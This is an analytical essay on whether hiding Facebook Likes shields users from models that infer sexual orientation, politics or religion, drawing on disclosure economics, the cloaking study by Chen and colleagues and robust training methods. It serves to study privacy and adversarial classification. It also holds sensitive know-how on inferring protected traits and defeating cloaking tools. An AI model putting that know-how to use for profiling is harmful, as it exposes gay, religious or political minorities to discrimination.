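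Counting can do much better if there are enough pages. With 1,500 pages, straight men would have 30 Likes on average and gay men 15. A model that flags everyone with fewer than 20 would catch about 40 of the 46 gay men and wrongly flag about 20 straight ones. Counting could therefore work in principle, but this example gives every straight man a long and similar record, and real records vary enormously. The median volunteer in the 2013 study had only 68 Likes of any kind. A counting rule would flag many men just because they rarely use the button. A man could also defeat it in a few seconds by Liking some basketball players, though that goes beyond withholding.

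Accuracy may be the wrong test, since a model that flags no one can be accurate but is useless to an advertiser. When nobody hides, the original model flags about 32 gay and 68 straight men. To match that by flagging every man who shows no clearing Likes, the model-builder would need clearing Likes that 886 of the 954 straight men have but only 14 of the 46 gay men have.

A government hunting for gay men might not care how many straight men it accuses. If it considers missing one gay man worse than wrongly flagging 21 straight men, it would rather flag everyone than no one, and it can use Likes that suggest a man is straight to clear him. Being able to hide Likes freely gives no protection against such a model-builder, because it will flag an empty profile.

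### When the trait is common

The result reverses for a trait that most people have. If everyone hides everything, the best guess about each person is that they have the trait. Chen and colleagues report that 59.6% of the users in their political sample were Democrats, so if everyone in it hid every Like, a Democrat would still be treated as a Democrat. The same reasoning applies to being female (61.6% of users) and being single (53.5%).

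Out of 1,000 users in that sample, 596 are Democrats, and suppose the other 404 are Republicans. Flagging everyone as a Democrat makes 404 mistakes and flagging no one makes 596, so the model-builder starts by flagging users who show no Likes. It is then much easier to reduce mistakes by using Likes to clear people. If 5% of Republicans and 1% of Democrats Like some page, clearing the people who show that Like fixes about 20 mistakes and adds about 6. Any page can reduce mistakes this way if Republicans are more than about one and a half times as likely as Democrats to have Liked it.

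Free hiding protects the Republicans in this sample, who can pass as Democrats by showing nothing, but not the Democrats. How well hiding protects someone depends on what people would guess about everyone who shows nothing.

This prediction assumes a model-builder who labels everyone by the likelier answer. A model-builder who can flag only 100 of the 1,000 users can't flag everyone who shows no Likes. If some Democrats still show their Likes, the model-builder will flag them first, and a Democrat who hides can drop out of the top 100. If everyone hides, the model-builder has to choose 100 people at random.

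### Why silence can give people away

So far the model-builder has interpreted silence based on how many people would be silent. In the early 1980s, economists studying sellers reached the much harsher conclusion that an observer should assume the worst about anyone who stays silent.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller with boxes that hold between 0 and 100 apples. The seller may be silent or vague about how many are in a box, but can't lie. If the label reads "at least six", buyers should conclude that the box has exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". If there is no label, they should conclude that the box is empty. The seller's best choice is then to state the exact number, even if he is the only seller and will never see these buyers again.

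The theory predicts unravelling, which happens in steps. An employer who doesn't want to hire gay men might ask four applicants to log in and show their full list of Likes. From the lists, the employer would put their chances of being gay at 2%, 5%, 10% and 40%. If all four refuse, the employer's estimate for each is the average, about 14%. The first man shows his list because that lowers his estimate to 2%. The average for the remaining three rises to 18%, so the second man shows his. That leaves two men at 25%, so the third shows his too. The last man can keep refusing, but the employer now knows he is the one with a 40% chance.

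Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result for a salesman who can withhold data but not falsify it. A salesman can always reveal everything and get what the truth is worth, so none ends up with less. Buyers' expectations are right on average, so none can end up with more unless another ends up with less. Every salesman therefore gets what the truth is worth, as if he had hidden nothing. Milgrom calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism".

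If this result applied to Likes, free hiding would be worthless. But Milgrom states that the result assumes the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back. In effect, the salesman can prove that he has reported everything he knows. Milgrom suggests that a more realistic model might be one in which the buyer can't check how many pieces of data the salesman has, but he does not work it out.

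Some models of data markets avoid the problem by assumption. For example, *Digital Hermits* (Miklos-Thal, Goldfarb and colleagues, 2023) assumes that how much users value privacy doesn't depend on what their data would reveal.

### When silence has innocent causes

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why company managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts when releasing it would affect only the share price. One answer is that a manager might not have a forecast. Investors can't tell a manager with bad news from one with no news, so they can't assume the worst. Hart and colleagues call their professor and dean example a simple version of Dye's model. The professors with bad evidence got 50 instead of 30 because they could pass as professors with no evidence.

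The same thing happens to the employer if some applicants have no Facebook account. Say that 16 such men, each with a 4.6% chance of being gay, join the four above. If the man at 40% refuses to show his list, he is one of 17 men with nothing to show, and their average chance is 6.7%. The man at 10% also does better by refusing, which raises the average to 6.9%. The men at 2% and 5% still prefer to show their lists, so unravelling stops there. The man at 40% then appears to the employer to have about a 7% chance of being gay.

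*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* finds the same pattern for a seller whose evidence is sometimes inconclusive. When he knows the product is good, he says so. When he knows it is bad, he keeps quiet, and buyers think his evidence might be inconclusive. Duke University's lecture slides *Disclosure models* (2025) add that unravelling can also fail when disclosure is costly. This matters for Likes too, since a straight man may not want to give an employer a complete list of his Likes.

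Innocent gaps are far more common in Likes than in any of these examples. Users in Chen and colleagues' sample displayed less than 0.5% of the possible Likes on average. For any particular page, nearly all users display no Like, and nearly all of them have a reason other than hiding a trait.

Suppose 10% of gay men and 1% of straight men Like *Wicked* (these figures are invented). Out of 1,000 men, about 5 gay men and 10 straight men have the Like, so a man who shows it has a 33% chance of being gay. If no one hides it, a man who doesn't show it has a 4.2% chance. If all the gay men who Like *Wicked* hide it, that chance rises only to 4.6%. Hiding the Like therefore lowers Daniel's chance from 33% to 4.6%, and a model-builder who knows that gay men are hiding it can't prevent this. If hiding were visible, the model-builder could pick out the five or so men who were hiding the Like, all of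 them gay.

Hiding everything is riskier than hiding a few Likes. Suppose 4% of straight men have empty profiles because they never use the button. If all 46 gay men then hide all their Likes, there are 84 empty profiles and 55% of them belong to gay men, so the model-builder has good reason to flag empty profiles. The gay men would be much safer keeping Likes such as Curly Fries, which are common and reveal little about them. When hiding is free, anyone can empty their profile, but a user who expects the model-builder to adapt should leave an ordinary-looking one. When hiding isn't free, a user may not be able to hide enough.

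### Hiding that the platform can see

All of this applies when a hidden Like looks the same as one that never existed. The platform can tell them apart when a user hides a Like with the cloaking tool, because it runs the tool and has records of both the Like and the user's request to ignore it.

The tool works as proposed if the platform records a cloaked Like as a 0. But the platform could instead record each Like as shown, absent or cloaked. It could even ignore what the cloaked Likes were and use only the fact that someone cloaked something. Suppose half of gay men use the tool and 5% of straight men do. Out of 1,000 men, 23 gay and 48 straight men use it, so about a third of its users are gay. Flagging everyone who uses the tool is then about as good as flagging the top 10% with the full inference model, without using anyone's Likes.

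This also brings back Milgrom's condition. A man with nothing telling in his profile would see that using the tool makes him look more likely to be gay, and would stop using it. The remaining users would then look even more likely to be gay. Some people use the tool simply because they dislike being profiled, which slows this down. If half of straight men used the tool too, the share of gay men among its users would be back to 4.6%, so using it would reveal nothing. A tool that is on by default would therefore protect people far better than one they have to look for.

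Some evidence shows how much a model can learn from a person's choice not to share. *I Prefer Not To Say* (Leemann, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2022) compared models that never used a particular feature with models trained on data in which people could withhold it. In data on reoffending, the share of favourable predictions for people who withheld their number of prior offences fell from 51% to 33%. In data on diabetes, it fell from 60% to 45% for people who withheld a glucose reading, and on some other datasets the drop was only 2 or 3 points. In most of the datasets, including these two, the researchers simulated the withholding and made its likelihood depend on the hidden value, so the size of the drop partly reflects their setup. However, one would expect that dependence if people withhold what looks bad.

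The proposed remedy is to train the model not to use the choice to withhold data as a predictor. In one example, three health insurance customers in New South Wales have the same basic plan. Two share their fitness scores and have treatment costs of \$3,000 and \$5,000. The third doesn't share and has costs of \$64,000. An ordinary model would predict \$64,000 for anyone on this plan who doesn't share. The new training method adds a copy of each sharer's record with the fitness score blanked out and the cost left in. The model then predicts \$24,000 for anyone who doesn't share, which is the average cost for all customers with the same state and plan, whether or not they shared.

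Some colleges make a similar promise about test scores. *Test-Optional Admissions* (2023) calls this promise "no adverse inference". If $t$ is the test score and $x$ is everything else in the application, the college replaces a missing score with $\mathbb{E}[t\mid x]$, the average over all similar applicants. An observer who also considered the decision not to submit would use $\mathbb{E}[t\mid x,\ \text{not submitted}]$, which is lower if weak scorers are the ones who withhold their scores. When Dartmouth College stopped requiring tests in 2020, it said it would review applications "without second-guessing the omission or presence of a testing element".

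Hart and colleagues argue against promising to ignore silence. Committing in advance gains the observer nothing in their model, so such a promise can't help and may hurt. They apply this to the right to remain silent. US law doesn't let a judge or jury hold a defendant's silence against them, while under English law since 1994, suspects are warned that failing to mention something they later rely on in court may harm their defence. Hart and colleagues conclude that courts should be free to draw adverse inferences from silence. But their model measures only how close each reward comes to what the person deserves on the evidence. It gives no weight to a person's ability to stay silent without being penalised, which is what a cloaking tool is meant to provide.

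Promising to ignore silence makes the model less accurate. When Leemann and colleagues let people withhold strategically in the reoffending data, a model that could use silence was wrong 36.7% of the time, one that ignored silence 40.9%, and one that ignored the optional feature 42.9%. So the model-builder still gains from offering people the choice, but it would gain about three times as much by breaking the promise. Leemann and colleagues prove that ignoring silence is the best policy under strategic withholding if the model-builder can't treat non-sharers any worse than it would have without the optional data. Many countries impose that limit on insurers by forbidding them to raise the basic premium for customers who don't share. Daniel would need a similar rule for cloaked Likes. He would also need an outsider to be able to check the platform's models, because he can't see from his own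 account whether the platform has counted his cloaking against him.

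## How many Likes must a user hide from a real model?

Daniel, the invented user, escaped his flag by hiding one Like. Chen and colleagues trained inference models on Facebook data and counted how many Likes each real user the models flagged would have to hide to escape. They published the work as a working paper in 2015, a workshop paper in 2016 and a journal article in 2017, and some of the figures changed between versions.

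### The smallest set of Likes behind a flag

The count depends on the evidence counterfactual, a smallest set of a user's data without which the model would not have drawn the inference. Foster Provost, one of the four researchers, had developed the concept earlier with David Martens to explain which words led a program to put a document in a particular category. For a flagged Facebook user, the set consists of Likes, and hiding them removes the flag.

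Daniel's evidence counterfactual is *Wicked*. Hiding Mac Cosmetics and Britney Spears together would also work, but the evidence counterfactual is the smallest set of Likes that works. A user the model doesn't flag has no evidence counterfactual, because the only explanation is a lack of evidence. A flagged user might not have one either, if the model would flag even an empty profile.

For a linear model, the set is easy to find:

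1. Add up the weights of the user's Likes to get the score.
2. Compare the score with the cutoff.
3. If the score is above the cutoff, hide the visible Like with the largest weight and subtract that weight from the score.
4. Add 1 to the count and go back to step 2.

The final count of hidden Likes is the user's cloaking effort. Hiding the Likes with the largest weights first always gives the smallest count, because no other set of the same size can lower the score by more. If the cutoff in Daniel's case were 0.5 instead of 1.3, hiding *Wicked* would lower his score to 1.1 and also hiding Mac Cosmetics would lower it to 0, so his cloaking effort would be 2.

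Two Likes are 40% of Daniel's profile but a tiny part of a heavy user's, so Chen and colleagues also calculate effort as a share of the profile. If $T$ is the set of users flagged for a trait, $\eta_i$ is the cloaking effort of user $i$, and $n_i$ is the number of Likes that user has, the two averages for the trait are

$$\eta=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{i\in T}\eta_i \qquad\qquad \pi=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{i\in T}\frac{\eta_i}{n_i}$$

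### Seven Likes out of hundreds

The data cover 164,883 volunteers in the United States who used the myPersonality application. Chen and colleagues built models for 23 traits, some taken from Facebook profiles and others from surveys. They turned every trait into a yes-or-no question. For a personality scale, "yes" meant the highest possible score, and for a measure such as the number of friends, it meant being in the top tenth. Few users supplied every trait, so the samples range from 2,490 people for drug use to 164,285 for gender.

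As in the 2013 study, the models use logistic regression on 100 components. For each trait, the researchers flagged the top 10% of users and ran the procedure on each of them. The table shows eight of the traits. The numbers of Likes are the same in the 2015 and 2016 versions, and the last column comes from the 2015 working paper.

| Trait | Likes to hide: all flagged users | True positives | False positives | Share of profile to hide |
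|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesbian | 3.1 | 5.4 | 2.8 | 1.9% |
| Gay | 5.7 | 10.9 | 3.2 | 3.8% |
| IQ of 130 or more | 6.6 | 3.4 | 7.3 | 2.8% |
| Democrat | 8.5 | 8.5 | 2.0 | 1.7% |
| Highest neuroticism score | 9.1 | 5.7 | 9.2 | 2.2% |
| Muslim | 11.7 | 27.8 | 2.9 | 9.6% |
| Uses drugs | 12.2 | 12.1 | 12.2 | 2.7% |
| Single | 13.7 | 15.5 | 7.9 | 3.4% |
| Mean of all 23 traits | 7.5 | 9.9 | 5.6 | 3.1% |

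Users in these samples had about 200 Likes on average, and flagged users would have to hide seven or eight. The average number to hide is no higher than 14 for any trait. For most traits, users would have to hide 2% to 4% of their Likes. The main exceptions are being Muslim (9.6%) and being 37 or older (7.7%).

Averages can mask large differences between users. Chen and colleagues plot the estimated probability of being gay for two men as they hide one Like after another. For one man, the probability drops sharply before he has hidden ten Likes, while for the other, hiding the same number barely changes it. The man the model rated most likely to be gay had Liked six of the ten pages with the largest weights in the model. Hiding the first few Likes does little for someone like him because many other strongly predictive Likes remain.

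Goethals and colleagues later found similar numbers using a larger sample from the same application and flagging a smaller share of users, roughly 5% to 8% depending on the trait. On average, flagged users would have to hide 2 Likes to avoid being classified as lesbian, 3 as Democrat, 4 as gay, 6 as Republican or female, and 8 as male. Democrats needed 8.5 in the earlier study, but the two figures are hard to compare because about 60% of that sample were Democrats, compared with only 17% of the later one.

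### Wrong flags are easier to escape

For 20 of the 23 traits, true positives have to hide more Likes than false positives to escape the inference. Muslims have to hide 27.8 Likes, about a fifth of their profiles, while non-Muslims misclassified as Muslim have to hide 2.9. Gay men have to hide 10.9, and straight men misclassified as gay have to hide 3.2.

Chen and colleagues initially explain the gap by where people fall within the flagged group. Suppose the cutoff is 1.3 and each Like that points to the trait has a weight of 0.5. A man with a score of 1.6 can get below the cutoff by hiding one Like, but a man at 4.0 has to hide six. If the model ranks most true positives above most false positives, and the scores are well spread out, false positives tend to be close to the cutoff. The gap should then be large for traits the model predicts well, and being Muslim had the highest AUC of all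 23 traits, at 0.95.

This also helps explain the exceptions. The model for an IQ of 130 or more had an AUC of only 0.62. The same weighted average that put the share of gay men among flagged men at about 32% implies that about 19% of the people this model flagged had such an IQ, compared with 13% of the whole sample. A model this weak is unlikely to score true positives much higher than false positives. Another reason people with high IQs had to hide fewer Likes is that they had shorter profiles. As a share of the profile, they had to hide more than the false positives, 3.5% against 2.6%. For drug use, the two groups had to hide nearly the same number of Likes, and true positives again had to hide the larger share.

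In the remaining case, neuroticism, false positives had to hide more by both measures. Only 0.4% of the sample had the highest score, and the same weighting implies that about 1% of the flagged users did. The figure of 5.7 Likes for true positives therefore describes a very small part of the flagged group. About 99% of the people flagged as Democrats were Democrats, so the contrast between 8.5 and 2.0 depends on very few false positives.

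Chen and colleagues tested the overall pattern with a sign test, which calculates how often 23 coin flips would split at least as unevenly as 20 to 3, and found it statistically significant. The test assumes the 23 traits are independent, but they aren't entirely. Three concern sexual orientation (gay, lesbian, and the two groups combined), two concern IQ, and most of the personality scales use the same people. The pattern is strong enough that this overlap probably doesn't matter much.

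### Likes that come in clusters

A user who Likes one page about musicals has probably Liked others. To test whether this makes hiding harder, Chen and colleagues built scrambled versions of the data. For each trait, they kept the number of Likes each user had but replaced the Likes themselves with random ones, drawing popular pages more often so that each page stayed about as popular as before. A user's Likes then had no connection with each other or with the user's traits. They repeated the scrambling 1,000 times and calculated the cloaking effort each time.

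In the scrambled data, flagged users had to hide fewer than two Likes on average for all but three traits, and fewer than four for every trait. Flagged users in the real data had to hide more for all 23 traits, usually several times more.

An invented example shows why clustering would have this effect. Suppose every telling Like adds 1 to a man's score, and men have one telling Like on average. If the Likes fall on men at random, about 8% of men have three or more. A model that flags those men has a cutoff of 2, and they need to hide an average of 1.3 Likes to get down to it. Now suppose the same number of Likes all belong to a fifth of the men, who have five each on average. The top 8% are now the men with six or more. The cutoff rises to 5, but the flagged men are further above it and need to hide an average of 2.3 Likes.

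The test does not show how much of the difference comes from clustering, because scrambling also breaks the connection between Likes and the trait. False positives suggest that clustering matters. These users don't have the trait, but their Likes still come in clusters, and they have to hide 5.6 Likes on average, far more than users in the scrambled data.

The difference is often smaller when measured as a share of the user's Likes. For lesbian women it almost disappears, because the women the real model flagged had to hide more Likes but also had about twice as many in total as the users flagged in the scrambled data.

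### A model that counts the same evidence twice

All of these results come from one way of building a model. Chen and colleagues also imagined a company that offers a cloaking tool for appearances but would prefer it not to work very well. Such a company could keep the tool and switch to naive Bayes, one of the oldest and simplest classification methods.

Naive Bayes also gives each Like a weight and adds the weights up. It works out each weight separately, by comparing how common the Like is among people with the trait and people without it:

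$$\beta_j \approx \ln\frac{\Pr(x_j=1\mid\text{trait})}{\Pr(x_j=1\mid\text{no trait})}$$

Adding these weights gives the right answer if Likes are independent of one another within each group. Otherwise, the model counts the same evidence more than once. Logistic regression avoids this by learning all the weights together, so pages that usually appear together split the weight between them.

Suppose there are three pages about *Wicked*, for the show, the cast recording and the tour. The same people Like all three, and they make up 10% of gay men and 1% of straight men. Seeing all three Likes is no more informative than seeing one. Either way, a man's odds of being gay become ten times higher, which raises his chance from the base rate of 4.6% to about 33%. Naive Bayes gives each page a weight of ln 10, or 2.3, and adds the three weights to get 6.9, which multiplies the odds by 1,000 and puts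 his chance at 98%. Logistic regression, with the usual penalty on large weights, divides the 2.3 among the three pages, so each gets about 0.8.

Naive Bayes is harder to escape because it inflates some people's scores more than others. If it tripled every score, the cutoff would triple too, and nobody would have to hide more Likes. Suppose the highest-ranked unflagged man has one relevant Like, for an unrelated page that is five times as common among gay men. Both models give that Like a weight of ln 5, so both have a cutoff of about 1.6.

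| *Wicked* pages still visible | Logistic regression | Naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 2.3, flagged | 6.9, flagged |
| Two | 1.5, not flagged | 4.6, flagged |
| One | 0.8, not flagged | 2.3, flagged |
| None | 0, not flagged | 0, not flagged |

The man has to hide one page from logistic regression and all three from naive Bayes. In this example, naive Bayes is badly wrong about people who hide nothing but right about a man who hides two of the pages. Only people who Like all three pages show any of them, so the remaining page still means a 33% chance, which is exactly what naive Bayes's score of 2.3 gives. Logistic regression splits the evidence equally among the three pages, so it counts only a third of the evidence for him.

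On the real data, switching models made hiding much harder:

| Model | Mean Likes to hide | Median trait | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on 100 components | 7.5 | 6.8 | Both versions |
| Logistic regression on the Likes themselves | 5.5 | 4.6 | Both versions |
| Naive Bayes | 56.8 | 26.2 | 2015 working paper |
| Naive Bayes | 50.6 | 25.5 | 2016 workshop paper |

The median is a better guide to a typical trait, because a few very large numbers raise the naive Bayes mean. In the 2015 naive Bayes results, users had to hide 377 Likes to avoid being inferred to be female and 254 to avoid being inferred to have the highest neuroticism score. In the 2016 workshop paper, these figures fell to 321 and 125. The figure for gay men also fell, from 20.6 to 17.8, but the one for lesbian women rose from 7.4 to 15.5. The logistic regression figures are identical in the two versions, so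 Chen and colleagues seem to have rerun only naive Bayes. In the 2017 journal article, they still report that a simple change of model forces users to cloak substantially more.

In the 2015 version, naive Bayes raised the average share of Likes a user had to hide from about 3% to 15%. People flagged as Muslim had to hide nearly half.

For gay men, however, part of the increase does not come from double counting. With ordinary logistic regression on the Likes themselves, they already had to hide 9.1 Likes, or 15.0% of their profiles, compared with 20.6 Likes, or 15.3%, with naive Bayes. The percentages are averages of each user's own percentage, so short and long profiles count equally.

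### What the harder model costs its owner

The company loses some accuracy by switching. In 2015, Chen and colleagues reported an average AUC loss of only 5%, excluding gender, where the loss was much larger. The AUCs they list for each trait give a bigger average loss, about 0.07 without gender and 0.08 with it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and the logistic regression models averaged 0.72 on the 22 traits other than gender, so a loss of 0.07 removes nearly a third of their advantage over guessing.

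| Trait | AUC: logistic regression → naive Bayes | Likes to hide (2015): logistic regression → naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|
| Female | 0.92 → 0.67 | 10 → 377 |
| Highest neuroticism score | 0.67 → 0.52 | 9 → 254 |
| Single | 0.64 → 0.64 | 14 → 106 |
| Democrat | 0.89 → 0.82 | 8 → 62 |
| Muslim | 0.95 → 0.89 | 12 → 31 |
| Gay | 0.89 → 0.78 | 6 → 21 |

The effort needed to hide increased most for the two traits where naive Bayes performed worst. A model that predicts neuroticism barely better than chance is hard to hide from, but it is of little use. The results for being single are better for the company, since hiding became more than seven times harder and the AUC didn't fall. For Democrats and Muslims, the company might well accept some loss of accuracy in exchange for making hiding much harder.

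An advertiser looking for gay men would find perhaps a third fewer of them after switching to naive Bayes, even if nobody hid anything. If scores follow bell curves of equal width among gay and straight men, a model with an AUC of 0.89 that flags 100 men out of 1,000 would find about 28 of the 46 gay men. With an AUC of 0.78, it would find about 18. This estimate is rough, since the real logistic regression model seems to have done a little better, finding about 32. The switch would be worthwhile only if enough users were hiding Likes to cause a larger loss without it.

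Naive Bayes is a crude choice, made to show that the effect exists. The wider question of how model-builders can respond includes whether a company could make hiding harder without losing so much accuracy.

### What the count leaves out

Chen and colleagues calculated what each flagged user would need to hide if the tool showed exactly which Likes to hide, but no one in the study actually hid any. A user without that list would have to guess, and would presumably hide more Likes or the wrong ones.

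The researchers also assumed that users would mind hiding any Like equally, because they had no data on how much users value each one. Daniel hid two Likes instead of one so he could keep *Wicked* for news of tour dates. Cloaking effort is therefore the minimum number of Likes a user must hide, and someone who cares more about some Likes than others may hide more. The researchers suggest weighting Likes by their importance to the user, and expect that this could change the results considerably.

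The model stays fixed, and each user hides Likes alone. If many flagged users hid their Likes at once, a platform that always flags the top 10% would end up with a lower cutoff, and hiding the same seven Likes might no longer be enough. The count also applies only to a single moment, and Goethals and colleagues found that the protection from cloaking individual Likes wears off as users Like more things.

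The volunteers also chose to share their data with a personality-test application, and people who keep a trait secret are missing from this sample, as they were from the 2013 one. If such people have fewer Likes that reveal the trait, the model would flag them less often, and they might need to hide fewer Likes when it did.

Finally, the models used only Likes. Chen and colleagues point out that if a model also used friendships, the tool might have to suggest which friends to remove.

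## How can the model-builder reply, and what limits the reply?

Flagged users have to hide seven or eight Likes on average, and some won't bother. Suppose every Like has the same hiding cost, so a user hides at most $k$ of them. In the earlier example, where the cost was 0.6 per Like, $k$ was 3.

The robust score is the score left after the user has hidden the $k$ Likes that count most towards the trait:

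$$r_k(L)=\sum_{j\in L}\beta_j\;-\;\max_{H\subseteq L,\;|H|\le k}\;\sum_{j\in H}\beta_j$$

Here $L$ is the set of Likes the user has and $H$ is the set the user hides. A user can escape exactly when the robust score is no higher than the threshold. When users can hide as many Likes as they want, $k$ is as large as the profile and no user's robust score is above zero.

In an invented example with a threshold of 3, one user, Marco, has three Likes of weight 2, and another, Felix, has twelve of weight 0.5.

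| Likes hidden | Marco's score | Felix's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 4 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 0 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 0 | 3 |

The model gives both men a score of 6, but Marco can escape detection by hiding two Likes, while Felix must hide six. If $k$ is from 2 to 5, the model-builder detects Felix but not Marco.

### Lowering the threshold

The simplest reply is to expect the hiding and lower the threshold, the reverse of the school raising its requirement to 150 books. If every telling Like had a weight of 0.5 and users hid at most two, hiding could lower a score by at most 1. Moving the threshold from 3 to 2 would then flag the same people who were flagged before anyone hid Likes. Users who score between 2 and 3 would now have to hide Likes to avoid being flagged, which they didn't have to do before.

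Lowering the threshold works less well when the weights are unequal. If $k$ is 2, the model-builder can catch Marco again by lowering the threshold to 1.9, since his robust score is 2. But this also flags someone with six Likes of weight 0.5, who has the same robust score and whom the original model didn't flag. Someone with two Likes of weight 2 scored 4, well over the old threshold, but he can now hide both Likes, and no threshold above zero will catch an empty profile.

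Lowering the threshold also hurts people who don't hide. Assume, as before, that the scores of gay and straight men follow bell curves of equal width and that the model has an AUC of 0.89. If nobody hides, flagging 200 of 1,000 men instead of 100 adds about 8 gay men and 92 straight ones. The model-builder therefore needs a good estimate of how many users hide before choosing how far to move the threshold.

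Hardt and colleagues tried something similar on their spam data. They shifted a standard classifier's threshold without changing its weights, and they also tried mixing those weights with the ones their own algorithm uses. The mixtures were often more accurate than either the standard classifier or their algorithm alone.

The model-builder can also leave doubtful cases undecided. *When In Doubt, Abstain* (Alkarmi, Huang and Liu, 2025) analyses people spread evenly along a line from −2 to 2, where everyone above 0 deserves a yes and anyone will move by up to 1 to get one. With a fixed threshold at 0, the quarter of people between −1 and 0 move up and wrongly get a yes. If the classifier declines to decide about anyone between −1 and 1, people who deserve a yes can still reach 1 and the others can't. The quarter wrongly given a yes before are now undecided, which is better for the decision-maker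 as long as an undecided case is less bad than a mistake. If it is more than half as bad, a narrower undecided band, from −0.5 to 0.5, works better. Moving the threshold to 1 would beat both, with no mistakes and nobody undecided, but the paper keeps the classifier fixed.

This reply works against someone hiding a trait only if an undecided result is nearly as bad for them as being flagged. An advertiser who can't decide about Daniel, the invented user from earlier, shows him no advert, which is what he wanted. But an employer or a police force might treat an undecided case as a reason to look further.

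### Spreading the weight over many Likes

The model-builder prefers users like Felix to users like Marco, and can make more users resemble Felix by choosing different weights. Suppose the same fans tend to Like twelve pages about musicals. A model that puts a weight of 6 on the most telling page fails to detect a fan who hides that one Like. A model that puts 0.5 on each of the twelve gives a fan who Likes them all the same total of 6, and he has to hide six Likes to lower it to 3.

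However, the spread model can miss people who Like only a few of the pages, even if they hide nothing. For example, a fan who Likes five, including the telling one, scores 6 in the concentrated model but only 2.5 in the spread one, which is too low for the spread model to identify him.

Compressing Likes into components tends to spread a model's weight over Likes that occur together. In Chen and colleagues' results, flagged users had to hide more Likes from the logistic regression that used compressed Likes than from the one that used Likes directly for 20 of the 23 traits. The exceptions were being gay, female or a Democrat. This only suggests that spreading the weight makes traits harder to hide, because the two models may differ in other ways too.

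A model-builder can also train a model specifically to withstand hiding. Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, treated training as a game against an opponent who deletes up to $k$ features from each example. They had in mind dead pixels in a camera and spammers who change their wording. Let $y_i$ be +1 if user $i$ has the trait and −1 if not. The method chooses weights to minimise

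$$\tfrac12\lVert\beta\rVert^2+C\sum_i\big[\,1-y_i\,s_i+d_i\,\big]_+$$

Here $s_i$ is the user's score, and $d_i$ is the most that deleting $k$ features can move that score in the wrong direction. The brackets with the plus sign set negative values to zero, so a user who stays on the right side by a margin of at least 1 adds no penalty. The term with $\lVert\beta\rVert^2$ discourages large weights, and $C$ sets the balance between that term and the penalties. For a user with the trait, $s_i-d_i$ is the robust score.

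Trying every possible set of deletions would take far too long. The worst deletions for a linear model are always the $k$ features that help it most, so Globerson and Roweis could turn the problem into a quadratic program, a standard kind of problem that computers solve efficiently. The program needs roughly one variable for each cell of the data table. The 2013 Facebook table would need about 3.3 billion variables, or about 10 million if cells that hold 0 were skipped.

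In tests, the method classified handwritten digits better than a standard support vector machine when some of the pixels were deleted. It also did better on two collections of email, though on one of them both methods did no better than guessing once more than about 20 words were missing. The tests deleted features at random, while someone using a cloaking tool would delete the features whose loss most harms the model's predictions.

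The method also doesn't quite fit the privacy game, because for users without the trait it guards against deletions that raise their scores, such as a straight man hiding his Like for Shaq. Nobody who wants to avoid a flag would do that. A better-fitting version would assume that everyone hides Likes that point towards the trait. But the penalty for straight men would then no longer be convex, so the quadratic program wouldn't work and the search for weights could get stuck at a poor solution. Assuming that only people with the trait hide Likes avoids this problem.

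Dekel and Shamir (2008), in *Learning to Classify with Missing and Corrupted Features*, give each feature a value and let the opponent delete any set whose total value stays within a budget. If a Like's value is how much the user minds hiding it, and the budget is how much the user values escaping the inference, this covers the case where Daniel would rather hide two minor Likes than lose *Wicked*. They also cap the size of every weight. If no weight is larger than $w$, hiding $k$ Likes can lower a score by at most $kw$.

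They made 1,000 artificial examples with 20 ordinary features, mislabeled a fifth of the examples, and then added two features that copied the label. A support vector machine put nearly all its weight on the two copies, so when they deleted both from the test data, it got 47.7% wrong, close to guessing. Their method got 22% wrong, and no method could have got below about 20%. In tests on email and digits, where an opponent picked the most damaging deletions, their methods again beat the standard one.

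A cap can make the model miss people with short profiles. With a cap of 0.5 and a threshold of 3, the model can't flag anyone with fewer than seven Likes that indicate the trait, however strongly each one indicates it.

### How much robustness is possible?

*Binary Classification Under $\ell_0$ Attacks for General Noise Distribution* (Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani, 2022) proves a sharp limit for an idealised case in which a record has $d$ measurements, each only slightly informative, and an opponent can change $k$ of them to any value. As $d$ grows, a well-designed classifier can cancel the opponent's effect completely if $k$ is well below $\sqrt d$, but no classifier can do better than guessing if $k$ is well above $\sqrt d$.

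The square root appears because each measurement differs between the two classes by only about $1/\sqrt d$ of its normal variation. To make a record from one class look like it came from the other, the opponent has to change about one measurement in every $\sqrt d$, or about $\sqrt d$ of the $d$ measurements.

For the 55,814 Likes in the 2013 data, $\sqrt d$ is about 236, far more than the seven or eight Likes a real user has to hide to avoid the inference. But Likes are very different from these measurements. A few are much more informative than the rest, they come in clusters, and most users have only a tiny share of them. The theorem suggests that a model could withstand hiding if the evidence were spread thinly and evenly, but it gives little indication of how evenly real evidence is spread.

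The classifier in the proof adds up the evidence after dropping the $k$ largest and $k$ smallest contributions. Applied to Likes, it would ignore each user's most informative Likes, whether or not the user hides them. If $k$ is 2, Marco scores 2 when he hides nothing, so a threshold of 3 misses him. Felix scores 5, or 4 if he hides two Likes, so he is flagged either way. Hiding Likes changes the score less, but the model no longer uses its best evidence about people like Marco.

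A later paper, *Generalization Properties of Adversarial Training for $\ell_0$-Bounded Adversarial Attacks* (Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani, 2024), shows that a model-builder can learn such a classifier from examples, whatever the data look like, and that with enough examples it gets close to the best classifier of its kind. Facebook-sized data may be too small for this guarantee to be useful. With 58,466 users, 55,814 Likes and $k=7$, the main term in the paper's bound on the extra error is about 11 times an unspecified constant. Since an error rate can't be higher than 1, the bound is informative only if that constant is small. Even if it isn't, the classifier might still work well in practice.

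Other recent methods prepare models for data that go missing by chance. *MIRRAMS* (2025), for example, blanks out extra values during training. In tests on 15 datasets reported in *Data Language Models* (2026), its AUC fell from 0.93 to 0.81 as the share of randomly missing values rose from 0 to 70%. Flagged Facebook users escape the flag by hiding about 3% of their Likes, because they hide the ones that most affect the prediction. A model's ability to handle random gaps is therefore not much evidence that it can resist cloaking.

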